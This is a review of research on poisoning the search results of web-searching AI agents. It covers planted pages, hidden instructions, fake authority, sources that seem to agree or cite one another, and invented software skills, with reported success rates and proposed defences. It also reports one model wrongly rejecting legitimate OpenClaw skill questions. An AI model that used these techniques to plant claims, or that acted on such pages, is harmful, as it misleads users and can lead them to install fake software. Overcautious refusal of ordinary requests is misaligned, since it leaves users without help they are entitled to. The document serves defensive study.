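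For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 harmless topics with almost no existing coverage, known as data voids, and published one page of invented claims about each on the real web. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The systems used, cited or listed the planted page in 31 per cent of 504 responses.

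Where the page was published made the biggest difference. None of the 15 pages on new sites that the researchers had not submitted to Google appeared in an answer. The success rate for the other 41 was 42.3 per cent. On a site more than six years old, the rate was 78 per cent with Gemini, 52 per cent with Sonar Pro and 38 per cent with ChatGPT. Adding statistics, citations and other features recommended for GEO had no detectable effect, though the test could rule out only a doubling of the odds, not a smaller benefit.

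These conditions favoured the attacker, because the user's question already contained the unusual term or claim and few other pages mentioned it. A page about the best water filter would face far more competition. Guerra and colleagues counted appearances in the answer, not how often agents opened the page, so their figures can't be multiplied by those from the product experiment.

Attackers may be able to make an agent search for an unusual term by mentioning it in text the agent reads. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) gave agents seven listings to rank, one of which mentioned an invented concept, such as an ingredient that doesn't exist, and recorded whether the agents tried to look it up. Within each company's range, the stronger model did so more often than the weaker one. The agents could make only one search, so they might have looked up the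 term more often if allowed more. The researchers supplied the search result, so they did not test whether a planted page would appear in search results or whether the agent would open it.

Looking up an unfamiliar term is usually good practice, and an agent can't ignore every term it doesn't know. The models could tell invented concepts from long-established ones almost perfectly. When the real concepts had emerged since February 2026, the models' scores fell to between 0.56 and 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

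An attacker can have a similar effect on a longer piece of research by planting a fictitious measure for comparing options. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted such a measure without adding any instructions for the agent. The paper reports 3,520 simulated research runs with various attacks and defences. The planted measure made the attacker's option the top choice in 16 to 28 per cent of reports, while ordinary GEO and injected instructions had almost no effect on the same budget. An agent that adopts the measure has a reason to look for pages that report it, which may be the attacker's pages.

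Some attackers can add text to a page that already appears in search results instead of getting a new page to rank. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an attacker who finds forum threads and similar pages that keep appearing in searches on a topic, then adds a short passage to one of them. According to Luo and colleagues, a change of about 13 words reached the agent in 57 to 76 per cent of simulated research runs, and the final report cited the altered page in 38 to 51 per cent. The agent has no reason to avoid such a page, since other people's writing gave it its title, address and rank. If the agent fetches the whole page, however, the planted words are only a small part of what it reads and may have less effect.

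## Once a page has been read, does it change the agent's answer?

Getting an agent to read a page helps an attacker only if the agent adopts what the page says. Chatbots in public use have done this. In March 2026, a Chinese television investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it across the web. According to Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

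Chen and colleagues built a test suite called SearchGEO to measure how often this happens and what kinds of page cause it. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they invented something for the attacker to promote, usually a branded product or service. Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of manipulation, for a total of 308 cases per model.

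The agent's first search always returned real Google results, with planted ones replacing the first result or the first three. Among follow-up searches, only related ones could return planted results. Another model judged whether the answer recommended the attacker's product. A recommendation counted even if it came with a general caution, such as advice to see a doctor. After the researchers corrected one judging error, none of the 572 clean runs contained such a recommendation, so the recommendations in the other runs almost certainly came from the planted results.

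| Manipulation | Planted results | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that gives the model an instruction | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Snippet that makes a claim its page does not | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Hidden text that states a false fact | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Source with false authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Sources that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
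| Sources that cite one another | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The attacks' success depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 264 attacks and GPT-5.4-mini all but two, while Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product 83 times (31.4 per cent). Cheaper models often did worse than others from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, failed 12.5 per cent of the time. The subject also mattered, as attacks using sources that cited one another worked in 66 per cent of cases about consumer technology but only 18 per cent of those about finance.

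An attack could also influence an answer without producing a recommendation. When sources that cited one another failed to get the product recommended, 15 per cent of the answers still moved towards the attacker's claim by at least 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with the clean run. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, since 2.5 per cent of answers moved that far after a failed hidden instruction.

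### Why false evidence works where instructions fail

Chen and colleagues argue that safety training mostly teaches models to recognise and refuse commands. False evidence gives the model a reason to recommend something without commanding it to. Someone who asks an agent to compare water filters wants what it reads to influence its answer, so the agent can't ignore every page that praises a filter. A model can tell from the text alone that an instruction addressed to it is out of place in a product review. But "this filter weighs 60 grams" looks the same whether it is true or false, so the agent has to check the claim against other information.

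The two kinds of hidden text provide the best test of this, because the researchers put both in the same hidden parts of the same kind of page. With Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden instruction worked on one of 44 questions and the hidden false fact on eight. The other 12 models resisted almost all of both, so this comparison depends heavily on one model. The larger gap between hidden facts and false authority may also have another cause, since the hidden facts were in an otherwise neutral page, while the page with false authority openly promoted the product.

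A second test suite supports the distinction. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, tested 17 models on 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, biased answers, harmful advice, injected instructions and misinformation. They added one unreliable page after five real results, and only in the first search. In the simplest setup, the software searched for the user's exact question and gave the model the results. Misinformation succeeded 72.9 per cent of the time on average and injected instructions 55.3 per cent. In a deep research system, tested with fewer models, the figures were 57.1 and 10.5 per cent.

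These rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. They had to draft 883 cases of injected instructions to get 60 that passed this and their other checks, but only 318 cases of misinformation to get the same number. So the true gap between the two is probably wider than the gap in success rates.

Search results can also mislead an agent when nobody has planted anything. The same researchers asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, with and without web search. With search, the model reversed its answer to 46 of them, often because it became more willing to accept a risky or unproven treatment.

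### More sources, or the same source repeated

The table mixes the kind of evidence with the amount, because sources that seemed to agree took up three places in the results and a source with false authority took up only one. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects in a further test with Gemini 3 Flash. One planted source from the agreeing set succeeded 39 per cent of the time, two succeeded 55 per cent and three 77 per cent. Repeating a single authoritative source two or three times made little difference. Those copies also pushed real results off the list, so the loss of real results can't explain the increase seen with agreeing sources.

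Agreement between sources, like a popularity count, is strong evidence only if they are independent. If a source is *r* times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false, then after *n* independent sources

odds that the claim is true = odds before searching × *r*ⁿ

Suppose the hiker's agent starts with a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a filter weighs 60 grams, and that *r* is 3. One source raises the chance to 43 per cent, and three independent sources raise it to 87 per cent. If one person wrote all three, the chance should stay at 43 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have discounted repeated sources when they were obviously the same, but not when they only looked different. The paraphrased copies also became more effective as Yang and colleagues added more of them to Wikipedia passages.

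Bi and colleagues kept the number of planted pages the same and varied how well supported a claim about an invented brand appeared to be. The claim appeared as a bare assertion, as part of an ordinary guide or review, or with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. They ran ten models on 120 shopping questions, with 770 planted pages among 72,039 real ones. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, so the agent had to open a page to read it.

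When Claude Opus 4.8 saw a planted result or page that named the brand, it recommended the brand in 29.7 per cent of runs with the bare assertion, 38.6 per cent with the guide or review, and 51.6 per cent with apparent support. Across all ten models, the averages were 43, 48 and 51 per cent. Apparent support had a larger effect on whether the agents noticed that the evidence was poor, lowering their average score for this from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2. Agents searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened some in only about 2 per cent of runs.

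These newer models did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini did in SearchGEO. The questions and pages were different, and Bi and colleagues counted even "worth considering" as a recommendation, so the results don't show that models are getting worse. But a score of zero on one set of planted pages doesn't guarantee that a company's models will resist another set.

### Does rank matter once the agent has the text?

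The agents tested by Xiao and Yu were much more sensitive to order when they had to open documents than when they received all the text at once. This suggests that rank matters only when opening a page takes an extra step. The results of SearchGEO's main position test seem consistent with this. Its agents received page text with the search results, although about 30 per cent of the stored real results had only a snippet. Three agreeing sources succeeded 77 per cent of the time at the top of the list, 64 per cent in the middle and 77 per cent at the bottom. For sources that cited one another, the figures were 69, 64 and 65 per cent.

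Dong and colleagues also supplied page text with the results. With GPT-4.1-mini, their unreliable page succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time when it came first, 90.1 per cent in the middle and 90.5 per cent when it came last.

However, Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found that a page's rank had a large effect even when models did not have to open the pages. They asked models to recommend products and put ten retrieved pages into the prompt, after replacing the leading brand on some of them with an invented one. When only the first page named the invented brand, the two most vulnerable models recommended it 27 per cent of the time. When the only page naming it was anywhere from second to tenth place, the rate was 1 to 4 per cent.

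The effort of opening a page therefore can't fully explain the effect of rank. Rank may matter most when the agent has little else to help it choose between claims. In Luo and Chen's study, one page named the invented brand and up to nine others named real ones, so no other page supported the invented brand. Xiao and Yu initially showed their agents one document for each answer. In the SearchGEO position test, however, three sources backed the same claim, and their agreement may have mattered more than their position.

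The tests that found little effect of rank also had limits. The SearchGEO test used one model and about 44 questions per position, so it could have missed a difference of 15 points. Dong and colleagues normally put the unreliable page last, so their filtering favoured cases where the page could mislead a model from that position. GPT-4.1-mini was also misled in nearly all of these cases, so a better rank could add little. Even so, when the page moved from last to first place, the share of cases in which the model was not misled fell from 9.5 to 5.4 per cent.

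None of these studies varied rank, the number of sources and the effort of opening a page together, so this explanation is still a guess. It also doesn't account for the product test by Ye and colleagues, in which a planted page did worse when ranked first than when ranked fifth.

### When the recommendation is to install something

Models that resisted the product recommendations behaved very differently when asked about software. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini which skill to install for ten high-stakes tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent to do a particular job, such as booking travel.

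With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. Claude gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and for eight of them it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or the idea of using an OpenClaw skill. When three planted sources recommended a skill that didn't exist, Claude refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the skill all ten times and gave the exact command to install it.

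Claude's perfect record under attack is therefore weak evidence that it can tell real skills from fake ones, because it gave no useful answer about the real ones either. The stakes seem to be part of why it rejected OpenClaw. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill only had to read information, it stopped doing so, although it still usually gave no useful answer. It also didn't wrongly reject any of eight ordinary developer tools, or another agent framework in three clean tests.

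GPT-5.4-mini's failures were more general. Across OpenClaw and two other skill systems, it accepted an invented skill in 17 of 18 matched cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely on what they learned in training. That reliance would protect a model on questions about antivirus software, but not on questions about software newer than its training data.

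Luo and Chen found a similar pattern with products. When invented brands replaced the leading brand on the first three pages, 12 models recommended the invented brands 23 per cent of the time for phones and computers, where a few well-known brands dominate, and 82 per cent for restaurants. Attackers may have the best chance in cases like restaurants, because people search most when neither they nor the model knows the answer.

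Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from a fraudulent GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

### Can more searching or reasoning correct the error?

More searching helped when it led to clean pages. Dong and colleagues allowed GPT-4.1-mini three, six or nine searches. When the model could stop early, the unreliable page succeeded about 74 per cent of the time whatever the limit. When the model had to use every search, the rate fell to 50, 44 and 37 per cent respectively. However, the later searches returned no planted pages. When the researchers required three searches, the page succeeded more often in the last search than in the first, probably because the agent could not check it afterwards.

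Bi and colleagues compared agents that searched and opened pages for themselves with models that received the full text of one search's results. Both models they tested recommended the invented brand less often when they could search for themselves. The difference remained when the researchers counted only questions where the model had encountered the brand in both setups, so avoiding the planted pages doesn't explain it.

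But the number of searches alone is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. In SearchGEO, DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, 4.9 times per question, and still recommended the attacker's product in 9.1 per cent of attacks. In the product test by Ye and colleagues, reading more even helped the attacker, because it led to more pages by the same promoter.

The evidence on whether reasoning makes models more resistant is mixed. Luo and Chen found that two small models recommended invented brands more often with reasoning turned on, by 18 and 9 percentage points. Bi and colleagues found that, with standard instructions, reasoning reduced such recommendations by 10 and 16 points in the two models they tested. One possible reason is that the models in Bi's study could search again when they had doubts, while those in Luo and Chen's had to choose from ten pages, where reasoning may lead a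 model to justify a poor choice. But Dong and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more resistant even when they couldn't search again, so the difference may have more to do with the models.

### How a false claim spreads through a research report

In a long report, an agent can adopt a planted claim in one section and reject it in another, so a simple count of successful attacks is not very informative. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much of a report matched the planted material. They used GPT Researcher, an open-source system that runs a first search, divides the question into sub-questions, searches for each one and writes a report. For each of 25 questions, they planted up to five documents that together argued for a false conclusion. These documents had to compete with real search results to be read.

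The researchers took 30 claims from each report and gave each one a weight:

contamination = total weight of claims that match planted ones / total weight of all claims

A plain fact has a weight of 4, a recommendation 5, a comparative judgment 6, a claim about causes 7, and a claim that frames the whole topic 8. If a report contained two plain facts and one framing claim, and only the framing claim matched, its contamination would be 8/16, or 50 per cent. With five planted documents, average contamination was 26.4 per cent. The researchers chose the weights themselves and didn't test them on readers. They treat the result as an upper limit because their simulated search ignored factors such as a site's authority and spam filtering.

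Planted documents could cause this damage by supplying false evidence or by changing what the system decided to investigate. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues saved the sub-questions from runs with one and five planted documents, then reused each set with one or five planted documents available.

| Where the sub-questions came from | One planted document available | Five available |
|---|---|---|
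| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Four extra documents made no difference when the system used the sub-questions from the one-document run. When it used those from the five-document run, contamination was much higher, even with only one planted document available. In one example, a question about commercial nuclear fusion led the system to investigate a fringe technology that the planted documents promoted. Those documents were then an obvious match for its searches.

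If this explanation is right, keeping the system focused on the user's question should help. Pan and colleagues repeated the original question to the system each time it planned new sub-questions, and contamination fell from 38.5 to 18.3 per cent on ten questions.

With three planted documents, overall contamination stayed between about 13 and 16 per cent however many rounds of research the system ran, but the form of the planted material changed. After one round, it mostly affected how the report framed the topic. With more rounds, more of it appeared as ordinary factual statements, which a reader would have to check one by one.

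## How can a retrieval system be designed so that false cues do less harm?

Designers can add safeguards before an agent sees a result, while it reads, when it decides to stop, and when it acts. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards against planted pages, but the support for others comes only from ordinary searches or from theory.

### Which cues to show

One option is to hide misleading cues. Hiding site names and addresses weakened the preferences that Song and colleagues measured, but names also carry information. The correlation between a site's preference score and how well its products met requests was 0.82 among the ten shopping sites each model saw most often, and 0.58 among the top 30. Without names, an agent therefore loses a fairly good guide to the shops it sees most often and a weaker one to the rest.

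Software also needs the address to recognise a copy of a known site with a misspelt address, or two results from the same site. A search tool could keep addresses for these checks and hide them from the model. Alternatively, it could show the model the address but remove lines such as "best seller", which any seller can write. Neither proposal has been tested.

Another option is to supply missing information so that an agent doesn't have to rely on a name. Song and colleagues did this by adding the same suitable price to a product from a preferred site and a matching product from an avoided site. They also tried telling the model either that a site's address has nothing to do with price or that the avoided shop is usually cheap.

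| Model | No change | Same price added | "Address is unrelated to price" | "The other shop is cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

The figures show how often each model chose the preferred site's product. Telling a model to drop its assumption barely changed its preference, while giving it the opposite assumption weakened the preference in every case. But the opposite assumption may be false, and to write it the designer has to know in advance which site the model avoids.

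Adding the missing price is more honest, and a search tool could do it by listing the same facts for every result. This takes extra fetching, and the facts are often unavailable. On a dishonest site, they would also be the seller's own claims. An agent may trust a filter's weight more when the tool lists it in a tidy field than when it appears in an advertisement, so the tool should show who supplied it.

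### Who writes the snippet

Search engines usually take a snippet from the page or its description, both of which the site controls. The search tool can write its own instead. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, built one that works in four steps:

1. It gets a normal result list, in which each result has a snippet of about 20 words.
2. It fetches each page and cuts the text into short pieces.
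3. It selects the pieces that best match the agent's query, and also those that best match the search engine's snippet.
4. A language model turns the selected pieces into a new snippet of up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

About 15 per cent of sites block the fetching. For those, the tool has only the search engine's snippet to work from.

Their agent answered 10 per cent of BrowseComp questions correctly with this tool, and 1 per cent when they trained and tested it with a simpler tool that searched a copy of Wikipedia. The two tools searched different collections, so the comparison doesn't show how much the snippets contributed. It also doesn't measure the effect of planted pages.

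Basing each snippet on the page's text should help against sites whose snippets contain claims that their pages don't. But a site could deliberately block the tool from fetching its page and so keep control of its snippet. The tool could label snippets for pages it couldn't fetch, or leave them out.

A fuller snippet could do more harm when the page itself contains the false claim. Suppose that such a page surfaces half the time, and that the agent then opens it one time in five and adopts the claim in half of those cases. If the agent adopts the claim 10 per cent of the time when it reads only the snippet, total harm under the earlier formula is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 9 per cent. If a longer snippet raises that 10 per cent to 20 per cent, total harm rises to 13 per cent.

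The model that writes the snippets can be misled too. It reads part of every page in the list, including pages the agent would not open, which gives hidden instructions more chances to reach a model. A cautious design would give this model one page at a time and no tools, so that a malicious page could affect only its own snippet. Alternatively, ordinary software could copy sentences from each page word for word. It would not follow any instructions in the text, but it could still pass on those instructions or false claims to the agent.

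InfoAgent's tool for opening pages has a similar weakness. It returns the one long passage that best matches the page's title. The site's owner writes that title, and so can influence which passage the agent reads. Matching the text against the agent's question instead would give the owner less control.

### Letting the agent choose before it reads

A search tool can also withhold page text until the agent asks for it. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such interface, IndexAct. It uses an inverted index, which lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. The agent sets a condition and receives a count of the matching documents and a label for that set. The agent can then narrow the set, combine it with another or ask to read part of it.

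An agent helping the hiker might learn that 4,000 documents mention water filters, that 600 of those also mention grams, and that in 12 the word "weighed" appears near the filter's name. It could then ask for only the sentences around "weighed". Until then, it would not have seen any titles or snippets.

Kim and colleagues first measured what fills an agent's context when it uses ordinary keyword search. On 100 questions, 74 per cent of the final context came from documents that annotators had not marked as evidence, though some of that text may still have provided useful clues.

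On 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, IndexAct answered 73.5 per cent correctly. The best rival interface scored 69.4 per cent and kept about twice as much text in context. All the agents used GPT-5.4 nano.

In a further test, the researchers automatically added short previews of the matching text. Accuracy fell from 74 to 70 per cent, and the agent saw 52.5 per cent of the marked evidence, down from 63.9 per cent. The agent received about the same amount of document text overall, so the previews did not simply overload it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the previews encouraged the agent to settle on an answer too early. Replacing the exact counts with "some" or "none" also reduced accuracy, to 62 per cent.

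These tests measured ordinary search, so any protection against planted pages is a prediction. An agent that sees no titles or snippets can't adopt a claim from a snippet or open a page because its title is appealing. But an attacker can still easily write a page that matches the agent's words, as it must, and can raise a count by publishing more pages.

The interface also requires direct access to the index. The owner of a private document store has that, but a developer who rents a commercial search engine usually doesn't.

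### Whose pages to read

Giving the model more results can reduce the influence of a planted page. Dong and colleagues found that their unreliable page succeeded less often when the result list was longer. They planted only one page, though, and an attacker who publishes several could cancel out the benefit.

One remedy, based on the marginal value theorem, is to treat all of one operator's pages as a single patch. Once an agent has read one of them, the others have less to add, so it does better to go elsewhere. Software could enforce this by capping each operator at one or two pages per question. This proposal is untested, but there is indirect evidence for it. When Chen and colleagues planted agreeing sources, one source misled Gemini 3 Flash about half as often as three did. A cap of one page might therefore halve the attack's success rate, provided the software knew that the three sources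 had the same operator.

A retrieval system could cap how many pages an agent reads from one publisher, but it often couldn't identify the publisher. The web address is a starting point, but one person can own many addresses, and thousands of unrelated people publish on Reddit or GitHub Pages. On such sites, the cap should apply to each account. The cap would also sometimes stop an agent from reading both a manufacturer's manual and its safety notice.

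A second proposal, also untested, is to sample more widely when the cues look suspect. In the forged-page calculation, plain pages became worth reading once enough of the good-looking ones were forged. An agent that can't recognise forgeries won't notice when that happens, so the software could reserve one of the agent's page openings for a random result.

Suppose the top three of ten results are planted and the agent opens three pages. If it follows the cues, it reads only planted pages. If it opens the top two and then picks its third at random from the other eight, it has a seven in eight chance of reaching an honest page. When nobody is attacking, the random pick usually leaves one promising page unread.

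Unlike an instruction to seek counter-evidence, a random choice doesn't push an agent that already has the right answer towards pages that dispute it.

### Counting a shared origin once

Three articles based on the same press release provide only one piece of evidence. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, call the original source an evidence root. They examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check, and found that 33.2 per cent cited several pages with the same root. This happens even without an attack, because honest sites often copy one another.

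To count by root, software has to find the pages that make a claim, trace where each one got it, and group the pages that lead back to the same place. Links, citations, shared wording and shared mistakes can all help. The earlier rule for combining sources then becomes

odds that the claim is true = odds before searching × *r*^(roots for − roots against)

As before, *r* measures how strongly one source supports the claim. The rule assumes that it is the same for every root.

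Suppose the manufacturer says the filter weighs 60 grams, two shops copy the figure, and a reviewer repeats it from the box. A forum user who weighed the filter reports 300 grams. The agent starts with odds of 1 to 4 for 60 grams, and *r* is 3. If it counts four sources for the claim and one against, it becomes 87 per cent confident in 60 grams. If it counts one root on each side, it stays at 20 per cent.

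Often the software will know only that some copying is likely. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) models a group of *N* searchers, each of whom copies a common clue with probability *c* and otherwise finds a separate one. All the copiers together count as one source, so the expected number of separate sources is

*N*(1 − *c*) + 1 − (1 − *c*)^*N*

For eight web pages, this gives about 5 separate sources if each page has a 50 per cent chance of being a copy, and 1.8 if the chance is 90 per cent.

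Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model, the judge, to score from 1 to 7 how well an answer uses its sources, but not whether the answer is true. A score of 5 or more means the main claim has at least two roots and the answer doesn't overlook a conflict between sources. The judge gave exactly the right score 83.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers used it to train another model to write answers from fixed search results, the share of answers that a separate judge scored at least 5 rose from 19.1 to 40.2 per cent.

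Careful attackers can get around this kind of check. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules for admitting claims to a memory that several agents share. One rule required independent sources and detected copies by their similar wording. It blocked every word-for-word copy of a false claim but admitted reworded copies in 72 per cent of test configurations. Given a perfect record of who had copied whom, the rule blocked the reworded copies too, but it still admitted the false claim 95 per cent of the time when a second source restated it independently.

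The agreeing sources that Chen and colleagues planted are a hard case of this kind because they look like different types of site and don't cite one another. Comparing their wording might reveal little, so a defender would need evidence that one person was behind them. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking where claims come from and checking whether sources are independent, but they didn't test such a system.

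Asking a second model to check the first has the same weakness if both rely on the same documents. *False Frontiers* (2026) measured how often search agents in training agreed on false answers. With a separate checker trained on the same sources, false agreement was 0.064 for a smaller model and 0.087 for a larger one. Randomly dividing the questions between the models lowered it only to 0.050 and 0.062. Dividing the source documents so that the models shared none lowered it to 0.004 and 0.001. This was a training experiment, but it suggests that a checking agent should run its own searches and read different pages.

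Summaries make it harder to see when claims come from the same source. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that groups of agents reading the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they took a majority vote or had a judge review the original material. The paper suggests that agents passing on a summary should record which passages support each conclusion and which connections they added themselves. That record would also show which conclusions to correct if a source turned out to be false.

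### When to stop

Agents often keep searching after judging the results useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to answer at most 7 per cent of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer only one of 284 questions, although it got 114 right when the software made it answer at that point.

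Writing the stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked. When the harness enforced the rule, allowing the agent only to answer after five useless results in a row, every model succeeded more often when the tool was failing. Across six patterns of failure, Haiku's overall success rate rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent. Telling agents their budget worked as well or better for some models, but the smaller models mostly waited until the last step to answer. When the budget doubled, they made about twice as many calls to the failing tool and were no more successful.

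The experiment used broken tools and only ten paragraphs per question, with no attacker. Planted pages look useful, so this rule alone would not catch them. An untested extension would count a page as new information only if it adds a new root or claim.

After several pages that add neither, the harness should make the agent leave the patch and try a different query or site. If the budget runs out, the agent should say that it couldn't confirm the claim. If the harness forced an answer instead, an attacker could publish eight copies of a claim and make the agent stop there. In the experiment with altered Wikipedia passages, copies made Search-R1 stop early.

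Decision theory shows how repetition can end a search too soon. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) recommends stopping when even perfect information would be worth no more than it costs. If an agent has to choose between two answers and gives one of them probability *p*, perfect information is worth

min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × loss from a wrong answer

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 units and another search a penalty of 2. An agent starts with a 20 per cent probability that the 60-gram figure is right. With the same *r* as before, reading one source for the figure raises this to 43 per cent. Perfect information is then worth 4.3 units, so another search may be worthwhile. If the agent instead reads three copies of the source and treats them as independent, the probability rises to 87 per cent. Perfect information then seems worth only 1.3 units, less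 than the penalty for another search, so the agent stops.

An answer that stays the same from one page to the next isn't a safe signal either. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that successive checks of a model's line of reasoning share most of its history, so they can all be wrong together. An agent that has read five pages by the same promoter has a similar problem.

Developers can also use training to teach a model when to stop searching. The method in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) tells the model to stop after several low-value searches in a row, or to search once more if it tries to stop while searches are still useful. Whether this helps against copied claims depends on how the method's measure of value treats repetition.

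### Warnings and filters

Adding a warning to the agent's instructions takes little effort and helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues wrote a warning that contains a ranking of evidence types and instructions to check whether a site is authentic and to require two or three independent sources for a claim. They also ran the same attacks inside the OpenClaw framework, with its standard instructions and tools. Each cell gives the attack success rate with no defence, with the warning and with OpenClaw.

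| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 31 / 25 / 34% | 20 / 13 / 13% | 17 / 6 / 14% |
| False authority | 27 / 25 / 59% | 23 / 18 / 11% | 25 / 5 / 16% |
| Sources that seem to agree | 73 / 55 / 64% | 34 / 14 / 23% | 30 / 7 / 18% |
| Sources that cite one another | 66 / 68 / 80% | 61 / 45 / 41% | 45 / 25 / 43% |

The warning reduced the overall rate for all three models, and with Gemini it stopped every attack that used a hidden false fact. But Gemini still recommended the attacker's product in more than half of the cases where sources agreed. Requiring two or three independent sources is a weak defense against an attacker who supplies three that look independent.

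OpenClaw helped DeepSeek and MiniMax but made Gemini much more vulnerable to false authority, which succeeded on 26 of 44 questions with OpenClaw, up from 12 without it. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment didn't isolate which part of OpenClaw caused the increase.

The test also required changes to OpenClaw, including an instruction telling agents to search. Without that instruction, Gemini searched in only 29 per cent of cases and MiniMax in 0.3 per cent. An agent that rarely searches will look safe in an attack test, even if a planted page would mislead it.

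Dong and colleagues found that a simple reminder about unreliable websites was largely ineffective. It worked better to have GPT-4.1-mini first filter out search results that seemed unreliable. The filter caught 44.2 per cent of the planted pages and cut attack success roughly in half. Most of the pages it caught weren't well disguised, so a more careful attacker would probably get more through.

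GPT-4.1-mini could often recognise an unreliable page when that was its only task, but it still used such pages when answering a question. The agents with the broken search tool showed a similar gap between what they judged and what they did. In both cases, having software act on the model's judgment helped.

A filter can also remove honest pages. In a sample of real searches, Dong and colleagues classed 4.3 per cent of top results as coming from content farms or similar sites. If the filter caught 44.2 per cent of those and wrongly removed 5 per cent of the rest (a figure assumed for illustration), it would remove 19 bad pages and 48 honest ones from every 1,000 results. Flagging doubtful pages would lose fewer honest ones, but it would again rely on the model to act on a warning.

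### What a reading agent should be able to do

No filter or warning catches everything, so the part of a system that reads untrusted pages should be allowed to take few actions. A model can mistake a page's text for the user's request, and if it can also spend money or install software, that mistake can cause serious damage.

When Chen and colleagues tested agents with invented OpenClaw skills, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the invented skill in all 26 cases across all kinds of attack, GPT-5.5 in 25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These agents only gave advice, but an agent with permission to run commands could have tried to install a skill it accepted.

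A safer design separates reading from acting. One model reads pages and can only fill in a short form with fields such as a product's name, weight and source. A second model, or ordinary software, receives the form but not the pages, and can act only within limits the user has set. When the agent is choosing a skill, the software could reject any name that isn't in an approved catalogue, however many pages recommend it. Anthropic's fetch tool already applies a narrower limit by opening only addresses that have appeared in the conversation.

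The separation mainly protects against instructions, because a weight field can't hold a command. It can still hold a false weight of 60 grams, so the system still needs the checks on sources. The form also discards details it has no field for, such as a reviewer's remark that the filter cracks when it freezes.

An agent with fewer powers can also read widely at less risk. In the forged-page calculation, the less harm a forgery could do, the more forgeries an agent could tolerate before good-looking pages stopped being worth opening.

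The software can ask the user for approval before taking actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments. It should do so sparingly, because people who see too many requests may approve them without reading them.

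## How can one test whether an agent's reading can be steered?

Suppose a tester plants a page claiming that the 300-gram water filter weighs 60 grams, and the agent still gives the right weight. The agent may have read the page and disbelieved it, seen its title and not opened it, or never come across it. The final answer is the same in all three cases, so a test has to track whether the agent came across the page, opened it, and believed it.

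### What to record

Pagadala and colleagues recommend saving the agent's queries, the ranked results, the version of each page it opened, the exact passages that entered its context, the reason the run ended, and the final answer. Leaving out any of the following measures can lead to a particular mistake.

| Not measured | What a tester could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent searched | It resists attacks, when it answered from memory |
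| Surfacing | It resists the page, when the page never appeared |
| Opening | It read the claim and rejected it, when it never opened the page |
| Text delivered | It ignored the claim, when the harness had cut the page off before it |
| Adoption along the way | The attack had no effect, when the agent believed the claim for a while |
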